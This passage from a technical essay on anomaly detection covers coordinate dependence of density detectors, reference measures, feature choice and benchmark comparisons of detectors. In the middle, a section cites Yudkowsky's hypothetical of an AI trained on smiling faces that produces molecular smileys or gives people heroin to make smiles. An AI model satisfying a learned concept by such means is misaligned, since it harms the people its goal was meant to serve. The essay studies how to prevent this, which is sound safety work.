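Suppose a learner replaces the measurement $x$ with $z = f(x)$, where $f$ is smooth and increasing. The instances between $x$ and $x + dx$ are the same ones that lie between $z$ and $z + f'(x)\,dx$, so the two intervals hold the same probability:

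$$p_X(x)\,dx = p_Z(z)\,f'(x)\,dx.$$

Dividing gives the change-of-variables formula, which also covers decreasing functions if we take the absolute value of the slope:

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

With several measurements, the Jacobian determinant of $f$ replaces the slope. Its absolute value is the factor by which $f$ scales small volumes around $x$. Density therefore falls where $f$ spreads instances apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

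For the logarithm, $f'(x) = 1/x$, so the change of scale multiplies the density at each point by $x$. The density at 19 rises by a factor of 6.3 relative to the density at 3, so 19 looks less unusual on the new scale.

The choice between the ball and the shell also depends on coordinates. In the example with 100 Gaussian measurements, the learner could describe each instance by its distance $r$ from the centre and a set of angles. The density in these coordinates gains a factor of $r^{99}$, which makes it zero at the centre, so an ordinary density threshold rejects the centre.

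### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that a detector with unlimited data and computing power should classify an object the same way under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, as an ideal classifier would, because coordinates only describe the object. They then show that density detectors violate this principle even when the density is exactly right.

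With one measurement, let $F(x)$ be the probability that a random positive instance is at most $x$, and use $z = F(x)$ as the new coordinate. This change divides the density by the slope of $F$, which is $p_X(x)$, so the new density is $p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1$ everywhere. With several measurements, the learner transforms the first one the same way, then replaces each later one with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones. This makes any distribution uniform on a cube if its density is positive throughout a convex region. A density threshold then accepts everything or nothing. The typicality test accepts everything, because every log-density equals the average.

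For example, the Gaussian fitted to the four numbers is centred at 10. In the new coordinates, every region that holds 90% of this distribution has the same volume, 0.9. One of these regions excludes only the numbers between 9.2 and 10.8, so it accepts −1 and $9^{999}$.

The designer of the coordinates can also impose almost any ranking. Let $s(x)$ be a continuous positive score that never comes arbitrarily close to zero. Leave all the measurements unchanged except the last, $x_d$, and replace that one with

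$$z_d = \int_0^{x_d} \frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The Jacobian determinant is $p_X/s$, so the new density is exactly $s$. Distorting a single measurement is enough to make ordinary instances look rare.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that requiring a standard distribution, such as the Gaussian that many image models map their data to, does not prevent this when there are at least two measurements. For any two points in the interior of the space, some continuous invertible map exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. To construct it, they first make the distribution uniform. They then swap the two points by rotating a small patch half a turn, with the rotation fading to zero at the patch's edge. This preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first step restores the original one.

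Coordinates as perverse as these are rare in practice, but ordinary ones can mislead too. In another of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a viewer. But the blacks spread over a volume 1,000 times as large, so black and white have the same density. A density detector flags only the dark grey, which looks almost black. (The article prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but its densities require $1/1001$.)

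One could object that an impossible instance has zero density in any coordinates, as Zhang and colleagues held for house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, and reply that even slight Gaussian noise would make the two sets of images overlap. A learner with a finite sample also needs a distance measure to decide how far the possible instances extend beyond the examples.

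Counting whole numbers, as in the guessing game, avoids the formula, since there are 11 from 3 to 13 and 15 from 5 to 19 whatever the scale. But one still has to choose what counts as a separate instance. Taylor's crystalline burritos were a negligible addition to the concept only because the post counted every arrangement of atoms separately. The count would be different if each item on a menu were one instance.

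### Stating where unwanted instances lie

A density is defined relative to a reference measure, which in most methods is ordinary volume in the given coordinates. Scott and Nowak define minimum volume sets for any reference measure that the learner knows in advance. Steinwart and colleagues say that the reference measure and the threshold together model the anomalies. Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour estimates implicitly use a uniform reference measure, so the user chooses only the threshold of the two.

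The alternative is to state the reference openly, as a distribution with density $q$ that describes where unwanted instances lie. The detector then accepts an instance if $p(x)/q(x)$ is high enough. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio does not change:

$$\frac{p_Z(f(x))}{q_Z(f(x))} = \frac{p_X(x)/|f'(x)|}{q_X(x)/|f'(x)|} = \frac{p_X(x)}{q_X(x)}.$$

Suppose the designer assumes that unwanted numbers are uniformly distributed between 1 and 100. The interval from 3 to 13 contains 10% of them and the interval from 5 to 19 contains 14%, so the first is better on either scale. If the designer instead assumes that their logarithms are uniformly distributed, the shares are 32% and 29%, so the second is better on either scale. The choice between the intervals now depends on how unwanted numbers are distributed, which evidence could in principle settle.

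Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, call the reference measure "a prior on the distribution for anomalies" and ordinary volume a noninformative prior. Volume is noninformative only relative to a scale, since a distribution that is uniform in $x$ is far from uniform in $\ln x$. They tested the assumption that anomalies are uniformly distributed by training on one class from each of five data sets, with 2 to 20 measurements, and treating the other class as anomalies. In some cases the learned regions did nearly as well as classifiers trained on both classes. This is encouraging for ordinary classification, but none of the anomalies were generated by a program searching for ways to evade the detector.

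They also tried a reference measure that follows the data. They drew points from spheres around randomly chosen examples, with a radius equal to the average distance to the tenth nearest neighbour, and then thinned out the points. This keeps the artificial points close enough to the examples to be useful when the data has many dimensions. In effect, it assumes that unwanted instances lie near the examples, rather than that they could be anywhere.

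A bad reference can be worse than none. If positive instances follow a standard Gaussian and the reference is a Gaussian with half the standard deviation, the ratio is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \tfrac12\,e^{3x^2/2},$$

which grows without limit away from the centre. The detector accepts everything far from the examples, because the designer claimed that unwanted instances are even rarer there. A conservative designer needs a reference with heavier tails than the examples have. A broad reference does not require a list of poisons, but as Le Lan and Dinh say, it is still "an explicit guess" about the anomalies.

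### Rescaling features and adding irrelevant ones

The next table shows which changes of coordinates leave each method's accepted region the same, assuming that the user keeps the method's other settings fixed. Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the examples' spread.

| Method | New units for one feature | Logarithm of one feature | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box | same | same | changes |
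| Minimum volume set for a fixed share | same | changes | same |
| Gaussian-kernel and nearest-neighbour methods | changes | changes | same |
| Mahalanobis distance | same | changes | same |
| Isolation forest | same | changes | changes |
| Density ratio with a stated reference | same | same | same |

The choice of units can determine whether a distance-based detector flags a poison. Suppose burritos weigh about 300 grams with a standard deviation of 20, and a poisoned one contains 50 micrograms of a toxin. If both are measured in grams, the toxin contributes 0.00005 to the distance, which is negligible next to ordinary differences in weight. If the toxin is measured in micrograms, the same dose contributes 50. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is the usual way to avoid choosing units, but it fails here because no example contains the toxin, so the toxin's standard deviation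 is zero.

Irrelevant features make distances less informative, as in the nearest-neighbour detectors, and they also make minimum volume sets accept more extreme values of the relevant features. If the only measurement is standard Gaussian, the 95% region extends 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. With 99 irrelevant Gaussian measurements added, the region becomes a ball of radius 11.15. An instance with ordinary irrelevant values can then be about 5 standard deviations from the mean in the relevant measurement before the detector rejects it.

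The smallest box has the opposite problem, because adding a feature can only shrink it. Recording whether each number is odd shrank it to nine numbers. If the learner also records the remainder after division by seven, the examples have remainders 3, 5, 6 and 5, so the box loses 7, 9 and 15. The box rejects these numbers only because the learner has just four examples.

A density ratio shows what calling a feature irrelevant amounts to. Let $u$ be an extra feature that is independent of the others and has the same density $r(u)$ in positive and unwanted instances. Then

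$$\frac{p(x)\,r(u)}{q(x)\,r(u)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

and the feature drops out. Positive examples can reveal $r$ for the concept but not for unwanted instances, so they cannot show that a feature is irrelevant. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) makes this point with two companies that look for different anomalies in cars and may need different features. *Red PANDA* (2022) proposes that users name the attributes to ignore, such as the angle of a car in a photograph, since they often know these even when they cannot describe the anomalies. For a conservative concept, this has the advantage that anything unnamed still counts. But if the user wrongly names a dangerous attribute, the detector will accept any value of it.

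### Leaving out what matters

A detector that receives only a list of features $g(x)$ must classify any two instances with the same features the same way. If the list omits toxicity, a poisoned burrito can match a training example on every feature. Any detector that accepts the example then also accepts the poisoned burrito, even if it accepts only exact feature matches.

In the guessing game, a method that uses only position and distance on the number line cannot learn "odd", because 4 lies between 3 and 5. The periodic kernel could, but only because its designer built parity into it. A nearest-neighbour detector with a distance threshold of 2 accepts 17 whole numbers, including the even numbers 4 and 14.

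Adding the remainder after division by two as a feature supplies the missing information, but the remainder also needs enough weight in the distance. If it counts the same as position, 4 is at a distance of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.4$ from 3, and the detector accepts it. If the learner doubles the remainder, the distance becomes $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.2$, and the detector rejects every even number and accepts ten odd ones.

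### Boundaries around causes

Yudkowsky wanted to draw the boundary around the causes of an AI's sensory data. Safe and poisoned burritos can look identical in photographs, so a boundary around photographs must include both or neither. In his example of an AI trained on smiling faces, a simple concept might include tiny molecular smiley faces, whereas a conservative concept of the causes might require a human head whose owner feels pleasure. He did not consider this a solution, because an AI that kept to familiar methods might still produce smiles by giving people heroin.

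If safe and poisoned burritos look the same, a photograph doesn't change the odds of poison. Among burritos whose photographs are accepted, one in a million will be poisoned if they come from a kitchen that poisons one in a million, but half will be if they come from a program and half of its designs are poisonous. How a burrito was made is therefore evidence about whether it is safe. This supports Yudkowsky's related suggestion that the AI should prefer buying ingredients and cooking them to building a burrito with nanomachines.

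To draw a boundary around causes, the learner has to infer facts that its sensors do not record, such as the absence of botulinum in the example burritos. It also needs a variable for toxicity, even though the examples do not vary in toxicity. It might never form that variable from a million scans of safe burritos, but it might from records of what happened to people who ate various foods. The detector then has to use the variable properly, which an isolation forest would not do.

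The dependence on scale remains even when the features describe causes. Le Lan and Dinh note that their argument still applies when the representation contains only relevant information and gives each meaningful variable its own axis. Stretching one of those axes can change which instances have the highest density.

### Learned features and metrics

Designers increasingly let a neural network or another learning method choose the features. Learning them from positive examples alone carries its own risk. Sohrab, Raitoharju and colleagues (2018) jointly fit a projection to fewer dimensions and the smallest sphere around the projected examples in *Subspace Support Vector Data Description*. They tested the method on 14 data sets using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The simplest version scored much higher than an ordinary sphere on four data sets and about the same on the rest.

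Moving an instance along a discarded direction does not change its score, so the accepted region is unbounded in the original space. The four numbers are described by their position and their remainder after division by two. If only one dimension is kept, the remainder gives the smallest sphere. All four examples have remainder 1, so the sphere has radius zero and accepts exactly the odd numbers, including −1 and $9^{999}$.

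Features learned for another purpose may leave out the information needed to detect outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that does not require features that separate cats from dogs. They then used Mahalanobis distance between the network's features to detect dogs. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random outlier scores as stranger than a random ordinary instance, was 0.537.

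In tests of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping only the feature directions most useful for detecting a given set of outliers raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the outliers, and in one network the best directions for one set made detection worse on two others. *No Free Lunch* (2023) likewise reports that nearest-neighbour detectors become less sensitive to the relevant anomalies when a representation captures too many other attributes.

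Recent experiments show that the choice of features can greatly change a detector's results. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Hamon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatically constructed features significantly improved isolation forests on five data sets. *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Butt, Hotho and Schlör, 2026) compares several learned representations of the same network traffic. An isolation forest reached an AUC of 0.958 with features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. With features from two newer methods, SCARF and TabICL, the best unsupervised detectors reached only 0.64 to 0.68.

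The TabICL features did contain the necessary information, since a classifier trained on labelled attacks reached 0.997 with them. The unsupervised detectors had no labels to show which directions in the features mattered. Rankings also varied across data sets, with TabICL features and a detector based on principal components coming first on one, fifth on another and ninth on a third.

A large gain may also have little to do with what the network learned. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examines an experiment on machine vibrations in which a representation supposedly trained on gravitational-wave detector signals reached an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.652 for one trained on ImageNet. The audit still found the difference on some selections of the data, but the remaining evidence was not enough to attribute it to the gravitational-wave training.

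Choosing a representation without any anomalies is therefore a problem in itself. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, derive a bound that shows what is missing. Let $m > 0$ be the difference between the average scores of outliers and ordinary instances, and let $V_{\text{out}}$ and $V_{\text{in}}$ be the variances of their scores. For independent draws, Cantelli's inequality gives

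$$\text{AUC} \ge \frac{m^2}{m^2 + V_{\text{in}} + V_{\text{out}}}.$$

Positive examples can be used to estimate $V_{\text{in}}$ but not the other two quantities. Wilkinghoff and Tan used 174 tasks involving faulty machines to test ways of choosing among 208 systems built from four pretrained audio networks.

| How the system is chosen | AUC points lost compared with the best system |
|---|---|
| At random | 7.9 |
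| Lowest variance among normal scores | 5.5 |
| Bound, with stand-ins that draw each feature from a random normal recording | 5.0 |
| Bound, with stand-ins that also include recordings from other machines and conditions | 4.3 |
| Bound, with stand-ins that swap short pieces of normal recordings | 8.3 |
| Real anomalies from related tasks | 4.4 |

The stand-ins for real anomalies serve as a reference measure. A poor choice of stand-ins did no better than picking at random. Good stand-ins did nearly as well as real anomalies, though only for the faults in these recordings.

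Training the features can rely on the same kind of assumption. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026) adapts three pretrained networks to scans of healthy retinas, using artificial distortions of the anatomy in place of disease. For all three networks, this adaptation improved detection more than any other component. Its success depends on real disease resembling the distortions in the ways the network learned to detect.

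## Benchmark comparisons of the classical detectors

Researchers usually compare detectors on data sets whose anomalies are already labelled. They hide the labels while each detector scores the instances for novelty, then use the labels to check whether the anomalies scored highest. Many of these data sets began as ordinary classification problems. For *ADBench*, for example, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) took sets of labelled images, treated one class as normal, and kept only enough of the others to make up 5% of the instances.

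### The ROC curve and two training regimes

Any threshold on the novelty score gives two rates, the share of anomalies that the detector rejects and the share of ordinary instances that it falsely rejects. Moving the threshold from one extreme to the other traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the first rate against the second. The area under it, the AUC, summarises the whole curve. For $m$ anomalies $a_i$ and $n$ ordinary instances $x_j$, it equals

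$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^n \Big(\mathbf 1[s(a_i) > s(x_j)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s(a_i) = s(x_j)]\Big),$$

the share of pairs in which the anomaly scores as stranger, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the anomalies are, so it can be high even when most of the instances a detector rejects are normal. Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, tested detectors on a set of network connections with very few anomalies. An isolation forest had an AUC of 0.994 and a one-class support vector machine 0.999. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the rejected instances are anomalies, was 0.19 for the forest and 0.97 for the support vector machine.

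Studies also differ in their training data. In the clean regime, the training set contains only normal instances, and the test set contains the remaining normal instances and all of the anomalies. In the contaminated regime, the training set also contains unlabelled anomalies. Some studies have no separate test set and score the training data itself. Only the clean regime matches learning a concept from positive examples. The difference matters because most detectors based on neural networks assume clean training data and often perform worse without it (*ICLAD*, 2026).

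### Three studies from 2016 to 2024

*On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Campos, Zimek and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 methods, all based on nearest neighbours. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024), the local outlier factor did significantly better than several of the others, and a score based on kernel density did significantly worse than most. The 2016 comparison did not include isolation forests or the one-class support vector machine.

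ADBench was far larger, with 57 data sets and 30 methods, 14 of which used no labels. Han and colleagues ran every method with its default settings and trained it on a random 70% of each data set, anomalies included, so the results are for the contaminated regime. The 14 methods without labels included the one-class support vector machine, nearest neighbours, the local outlier factor and the isolation forest, and none was significantly better than the rest.

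Differences appeared when they replaced the real anomalies with artificial ones of a known type:

- **Local anomalies** came from the same clusters as the normal instances but with five times the variance. The local outlier factor was significantly better than every other method.
- **Global anomalies** were uniform over a box slightly larger than the range of the data. Nearest neighbours were significantly better than the rest.
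- **Dependency anomalies** had ordinary values in each measurement but ignored the relationships between measurements. Nearest neighbours did best and the local outlier factor came second.
- **Clustered anomalies** formed groups away from the normal instances. The one-class support vector machine did best, and the local outlier factor did badly.

Bouman and colleagues ran 33 methods on 52 data sets, with real anomalies and no separate test set. They dropped two data sets on which almost every method was close to guessing. The remaining ones fell into two main groups according to which methods did well on them. In the 17 "local" data sets, anomalies seem to lie where the density is low compared with nearby clusters, and in the 32 "global" ones, where it is low overall. (One data set fitted neither group.)

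| Method | Mean AUC, 50 data sets | 17 local | 32 global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.849 |
| Isolation forest | 0.759 | 0.637 | 0.837 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.743 | 0.693 | about 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours (mean distance) | 0.741 | 0.737 | about 0.75 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.723 | 0.573 | about 0.81 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.617 | 0.695 | about 0.58 |

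(The approximate values follow from the other two columns.)

Over all the data sets, the extended isolation forest was significantly better than 14 methods, including the local outlier factor, but not significantly better than the other four in the table. The test compares average ranks. With 33 methods and 50 data sets, two average ranks have to differ by about seven places to count as significant, so the test could easily miss real differences. On the local data sets, nearest neighbours significantly beat 17 methods, including the one-class support vector machine. Bouman and colleagues conclude that two methods are enough for data like these: nearest neighbours for local anomalies and the extended isolation forest for global ones.

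### Comparisons with pretrained models

Several of the newest detectors build on neural networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. The best known, TabPFN, takes a whole table as input and makes predictions for new rows without further training. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) uses it in two detectors. The simpler, ZEN, converts each instance into TabPFN's internal features and measures the distance to its nearest neighbours in that feature space. FOCUS first adjusts the network so that the training examples move closer to a common centre, an idea taken from Deep SVDD.

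The comparison covers 18 methods on 47 ADBench data sets in both regimes, with no method tuned to a particular data set. The table shows mean AUCs in percent.

| Method | Clean AUC | Clean average rank | Contaminated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 85.9 | 4.9 | 80.0 |
| ZEN | 85.2 | 5.6 | 79.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1 | 4.4 | 73.9 |
| Local outlier factor | 82.9 | 6.2 | 65.4 |
| Isolation forest | 79.6 | 8.4 | 76.4 |
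| One-class support vector machine | 75.6 | 10.8 | 70.1 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.7 | 11.8 | 70.9 |

The ranking of the classical methods depends on whether the training data contains anomalies. With clean training data, nearest neighbours has the best average rank of all 18 methods and is well ahead of the isolation forest. With contaminated data, nearest neighbours loses 11 points and the local outlier factor loses 17, because a test anomaly that resembles a training anomaly now has a close neighbour. The isolation forest loses only about three points and becomes the best classical method.

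FOCUS performed significantly better than every rival method when the training set was contaminated with anomalies. Most of this gain did not come from the pretrained features alone, since nearest-neighbour distances between TabPFN's features gave an AUC of 74.1, almost the same as distances between the raw measurements. The largest improvement, 2.8 points, came from giving less weight to training examples that lie far from the others, because those are often undetected anomalies. In a clean training set, the same step would reduce the weight of rare but genuine kinds, such as the bean burritos.

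Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, trained a detector, OutFormer, entirely on artificial tables with labelled outliers. They compared it with 11 other methods on ADBench data with clean training sets. OutFormer had the best average rank, 4.0, followed by a detector based on TabPFN at 4.7 and nearest neighbours at 5.1. The local outlier factor averaged 6.0 and the isolation forest 8.5. In their own tests, OutFormer's advantage was not significant at the usual 0.05 level against nearest neighbours (p = 0.06) or the TabPFN detector (p = 0.12), although Ding and colleagues say that it significantly outperforms all of its rivals on ADBench.

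With clean positive examples, a method that predates neural networks still performs about as well as the best pretrained methods on this benchmark. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) also describes the isolation forest, nearest neighbours, the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine as competitive baselines.

The performance of detectors pretrained on outliers also depends on the type of outlier used in pretraining. Ding and colleagues trained one version only on outliers that broke the usual dependence between measurements. It reached an AUC of 0.994 on new outliers of that type, but only 0.748 on outliers made by inflating the variance of a Gaussian cluster. Without pretraining, nearest neighbours scored 0.849 and 0.864 on the two types, and the isolation forest scored 0.677 and 0.742.

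### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of data sets strongly affects how the detectors rank. In *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026), the isolation forest had an AUC of 0.91 on one set of thyroid records, compared with 0.69 for nearest neighbours and 0.56 for the one-class support vector machine. On heart data, the support vector machine came first with 0.97, followed by the forest with 0.92 and nearest neighbours with 0.90. A benchmark with more data sets like the thyroid records would favour the forest.

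Campos and colleagues found the local outlier factor to be among the best methods. Bouman and colleagues later disagreed, and they explain the disagreement partly by the difference between local and global anomalies. The local outlier factor still does well on local anomalies, but most of the data sets in the later study had global ones. Bouman and colleagues also suspect that the earlier data sets contained too few anomalies for them to hide one another.

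Settings also affect the results, especially when researchers use labels to choose them. Bouman and colleagues describe an experiment by Soenen and colleagues in which the one-class support vector machine came last of six methods unless it had a much larger labelled validation set than the others. Bouman and colleagues used no labels and averaged each method over a range of settings. For the one-class support vector machine, they used values of $\nu$ from 0.5 to 0.9, at which it rejects roughly half or more of a large training set. A designer who trusts the positive examples would choose a much smaller $\nu$, so their result for this method is weak evidence of how it would perform on a conservative concept.

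The cluster-based local outlier factor, which compares instances with nearby large clusters, had the best average result of the unsupervised methods in ADBench but the worst in Bouman and colleagues' study, with a mean AUC of 0.515. A version that does not weight clusters by their size reached 0.740, so the method's rankings may differ because the two studies used different versions.

Duplicate records changed the main result of one study. The preprint of Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes's *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) excluded duplicates, and the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour significantly beat more methods than any other detector did. The final version kept the duplicates and changed a few of the data sets. The mean AUC of the nearest-neighbour method fell from 0.769 to 0.745, and the extended isolation forest became the detector that significantly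 beat the most methods. In one data set of network connections, the 2,211 anomalies contained only 72 distinct records, each repeated about 31 times on average. An anomaly that appears 30 times is at distance zero from its 29 nearest neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour detector rates it as perfectly normal.

Bershtman and Cohen found a related flaw in ADBench's official code. In the twelve data sets with fewer than 1,000 instances, the code duplicates instances before splitting the data into training and test sets, so most test instances have an exact copy in the training set. A detector that uses only the distance to the nearest neighbour would give each of these test instances a score of zero, whether it was normal or not. Bershtman and Cohen corrected this for their own comparison.

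Scaling also affects methods that use distances. Bershtman and Cohen scaled each measurement by its lowest and highest training values, while Bouman and colleagues used the median and the range of the middle half. If a recording error turns 19 into 1,900, the first scaling squeezes 3, 5 and 13 into about half a percent of the range. The second is much less sensitive to extreme values. An isolation forest gives the same scores with either scaling.

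*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reviewed twelve popular methods and found such inconsistencies throughout the literature, including in which class researchers treated as positive. That choice can reverse a result. Bouman and colleagues swapped the normal and anomalous labels on three data sets because the methods had done worse than guessing.

### What a good ranking leaves out

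A detector may do well on a benchmark because its anomalies are easy to detect. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested a simple rule that looks for extreme values in each measurement separately. The rule performed about as well as leading detectors on the ADBench data sets. But it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither of the anomaly's coordinates is extreme.

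A perfect AUC gives little information about the region a detector accepts, as an example with four training numbers shows. Suppose three detectors are trained on 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the test set contains 7, 11 and 17 as new members of the concept. The first detector uses the number itself as its novelty score, so larger numbers count as more novel. The second uses the distance from the mean, 10, and the third uses the distance to the nearest training example. Each has the strictest threshold that accepts all seven members.

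| Novelty score | Whole numbers admitted | AUC against 28, 40, 60 | AUC against −1, −10, −50 | AUC against 4, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | infinitely many | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Distance from 10 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Distance to the nearest example | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the benchmark contains only large anomalies, all three detectors get a perfect score, even though the first accepts every number below 19. Negative anomalies reveal this flaw. When the anomalies are 4 and 14, the detector with the smallest accepted region ranks last, because both numbers are closer to an example than 7, 11 and 17 are.

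A detector can have a perfect AUC on any finite test set while accepting almost everything. For example, it could rank the test set perfectly and give the lowest possible novelty score to every instance outside it. Real detectors aren't built this way, but an isolation forest can rank a benchmark's anomalies well and still accept an unbounded region.

The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. On forest-cover data, Goix's isolation forest had an AUC of 0.863, but Bates and colleagues' forests caught only 1.2% of the outliers in a version of the same data because they were calibrated to keep false rejections low.

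### Mass-volume and excess-mass curves

Two measures address the size of the region directly and need no labelled anomalies. Let $\mu(s \le t)$ be the volume that a detector accepts at threshold $t$, and $P(s \le t)$ the share of positive instances that it accepts. The mass-volume curve gives the volume needed to accept a share $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{MV}_s(\alpha) = \min_t\{\mu(s \le t) : P(s \le t) \ge \alpha\}.$$

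The excess-mass curve, which Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, introduced as a way to judge novelty scores, applies Hartigan's criterion at every penalty $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{EM}_s(\lambda) = \max_t\{P(s \le t) - \lambda\,\mu(s \le t)\}.$$

A score that ranks instances by their true density has the lowest possible mass-volume curve and the highest possible excess-mass curve. Both curves depend only on the ranking, so rescaling the score changes neither.

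The mass-volume curve is closely related to the AUC. Suppose the space has a total volume of one and anomalies are uniform over it. If a positive instance has score $u$, a random anomaly scores as stranger with probability $1 - \mu(s \le u)$. Averaging over positive instances, and assuming there are no ties, gives

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \int_0^1 \mathrm{MV}_s(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

The area under the mass-volume curve therefore measures how well a detector would do on a benchmark with anomalies spread evenly over the whole space. ADBench's artificial global anomalies are close to evenly spread, and nearest neighbours did best on them.

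Goix reduced each curve to a single number. The mass-volume score is the area under the curve between shares of 90% and 99.9%, and lower is better. The excess-mass score is the area over a range of small penalties, and higher is better. He then compared the isolation forest, the one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor on 12 data sets with clean training data, which gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The detector with the better excess-mass score also had the higher AUC in 78% of these comparisons. For mass-volume, the figure was 75%.

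Goix concludes that labels are almost unnecessary. That seems too strong, since guessing would agree half the time and the 36 comparisons involve only three methods. Two of the data sets also show that the disagreements are informative.

| Method | Shuttle: AUC | Shuttle: mass-volume | Wilt: AUC | Wilt: mass-volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.996 | 5,700 | 0.491 | 2,100 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.992 | 20 | 0.325 | 450 |
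| Local outlier factor | 0.999 | 2,000,000 | 0.698 | 1,600 |

On the shuttle data, all three detectors rank the anomalies almost perfectly, but the local outlier factor's region has about 100,000 times the volume of the support vector machine's. Goix considers the AUCs too close to order the detectors clearly. For a conservative concept, though, the volume is more useful than the AUC, and the detector with the highest AUC has the loosest region.

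On the wilt data, the support vector machine has the smallest volume but ranks the anomalies worse than chance. Goix suggests that these anomalies may form a cluster close to the normal data. The region could then be as tight as the mass-volume score indicates, and the detector could still miss the anomalies because they lie inside it.

The volumes are hard to measure. Goix estimated them by scattering random points and counting how many the detector accepted, which works only for continuous data with fewer than eight measurements per example. In higher dimensions, almost all of the points miss the accepted region, as they did with an artificial background. The points must also come from a bounded area. An isolation forest usually accepts an infinite volume, so the finite values in the table leave out what it accepts beyond that area.

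For data with more measurements, including the shuttle data, Goix picked five measurements at random, trained a new detector on only those, and computed its score. He averaged the scores over 50 such draws. The average describes how a method behaves on small subsets of the measurements, not the region of the detector that someone would use. It also misses any pattern that involves more than five measurements. If each burrito had 1,000 measurements, about 78% of them would never appear in any of the 50 draws, and the amount of botulinum could easily be one of those.

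*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2021) includes both curves among its strategies for choosing a detector without labels. Their rankings still depend on how the designer measures volume, so taking the logarithm of one measurement can change which detector ranks first.
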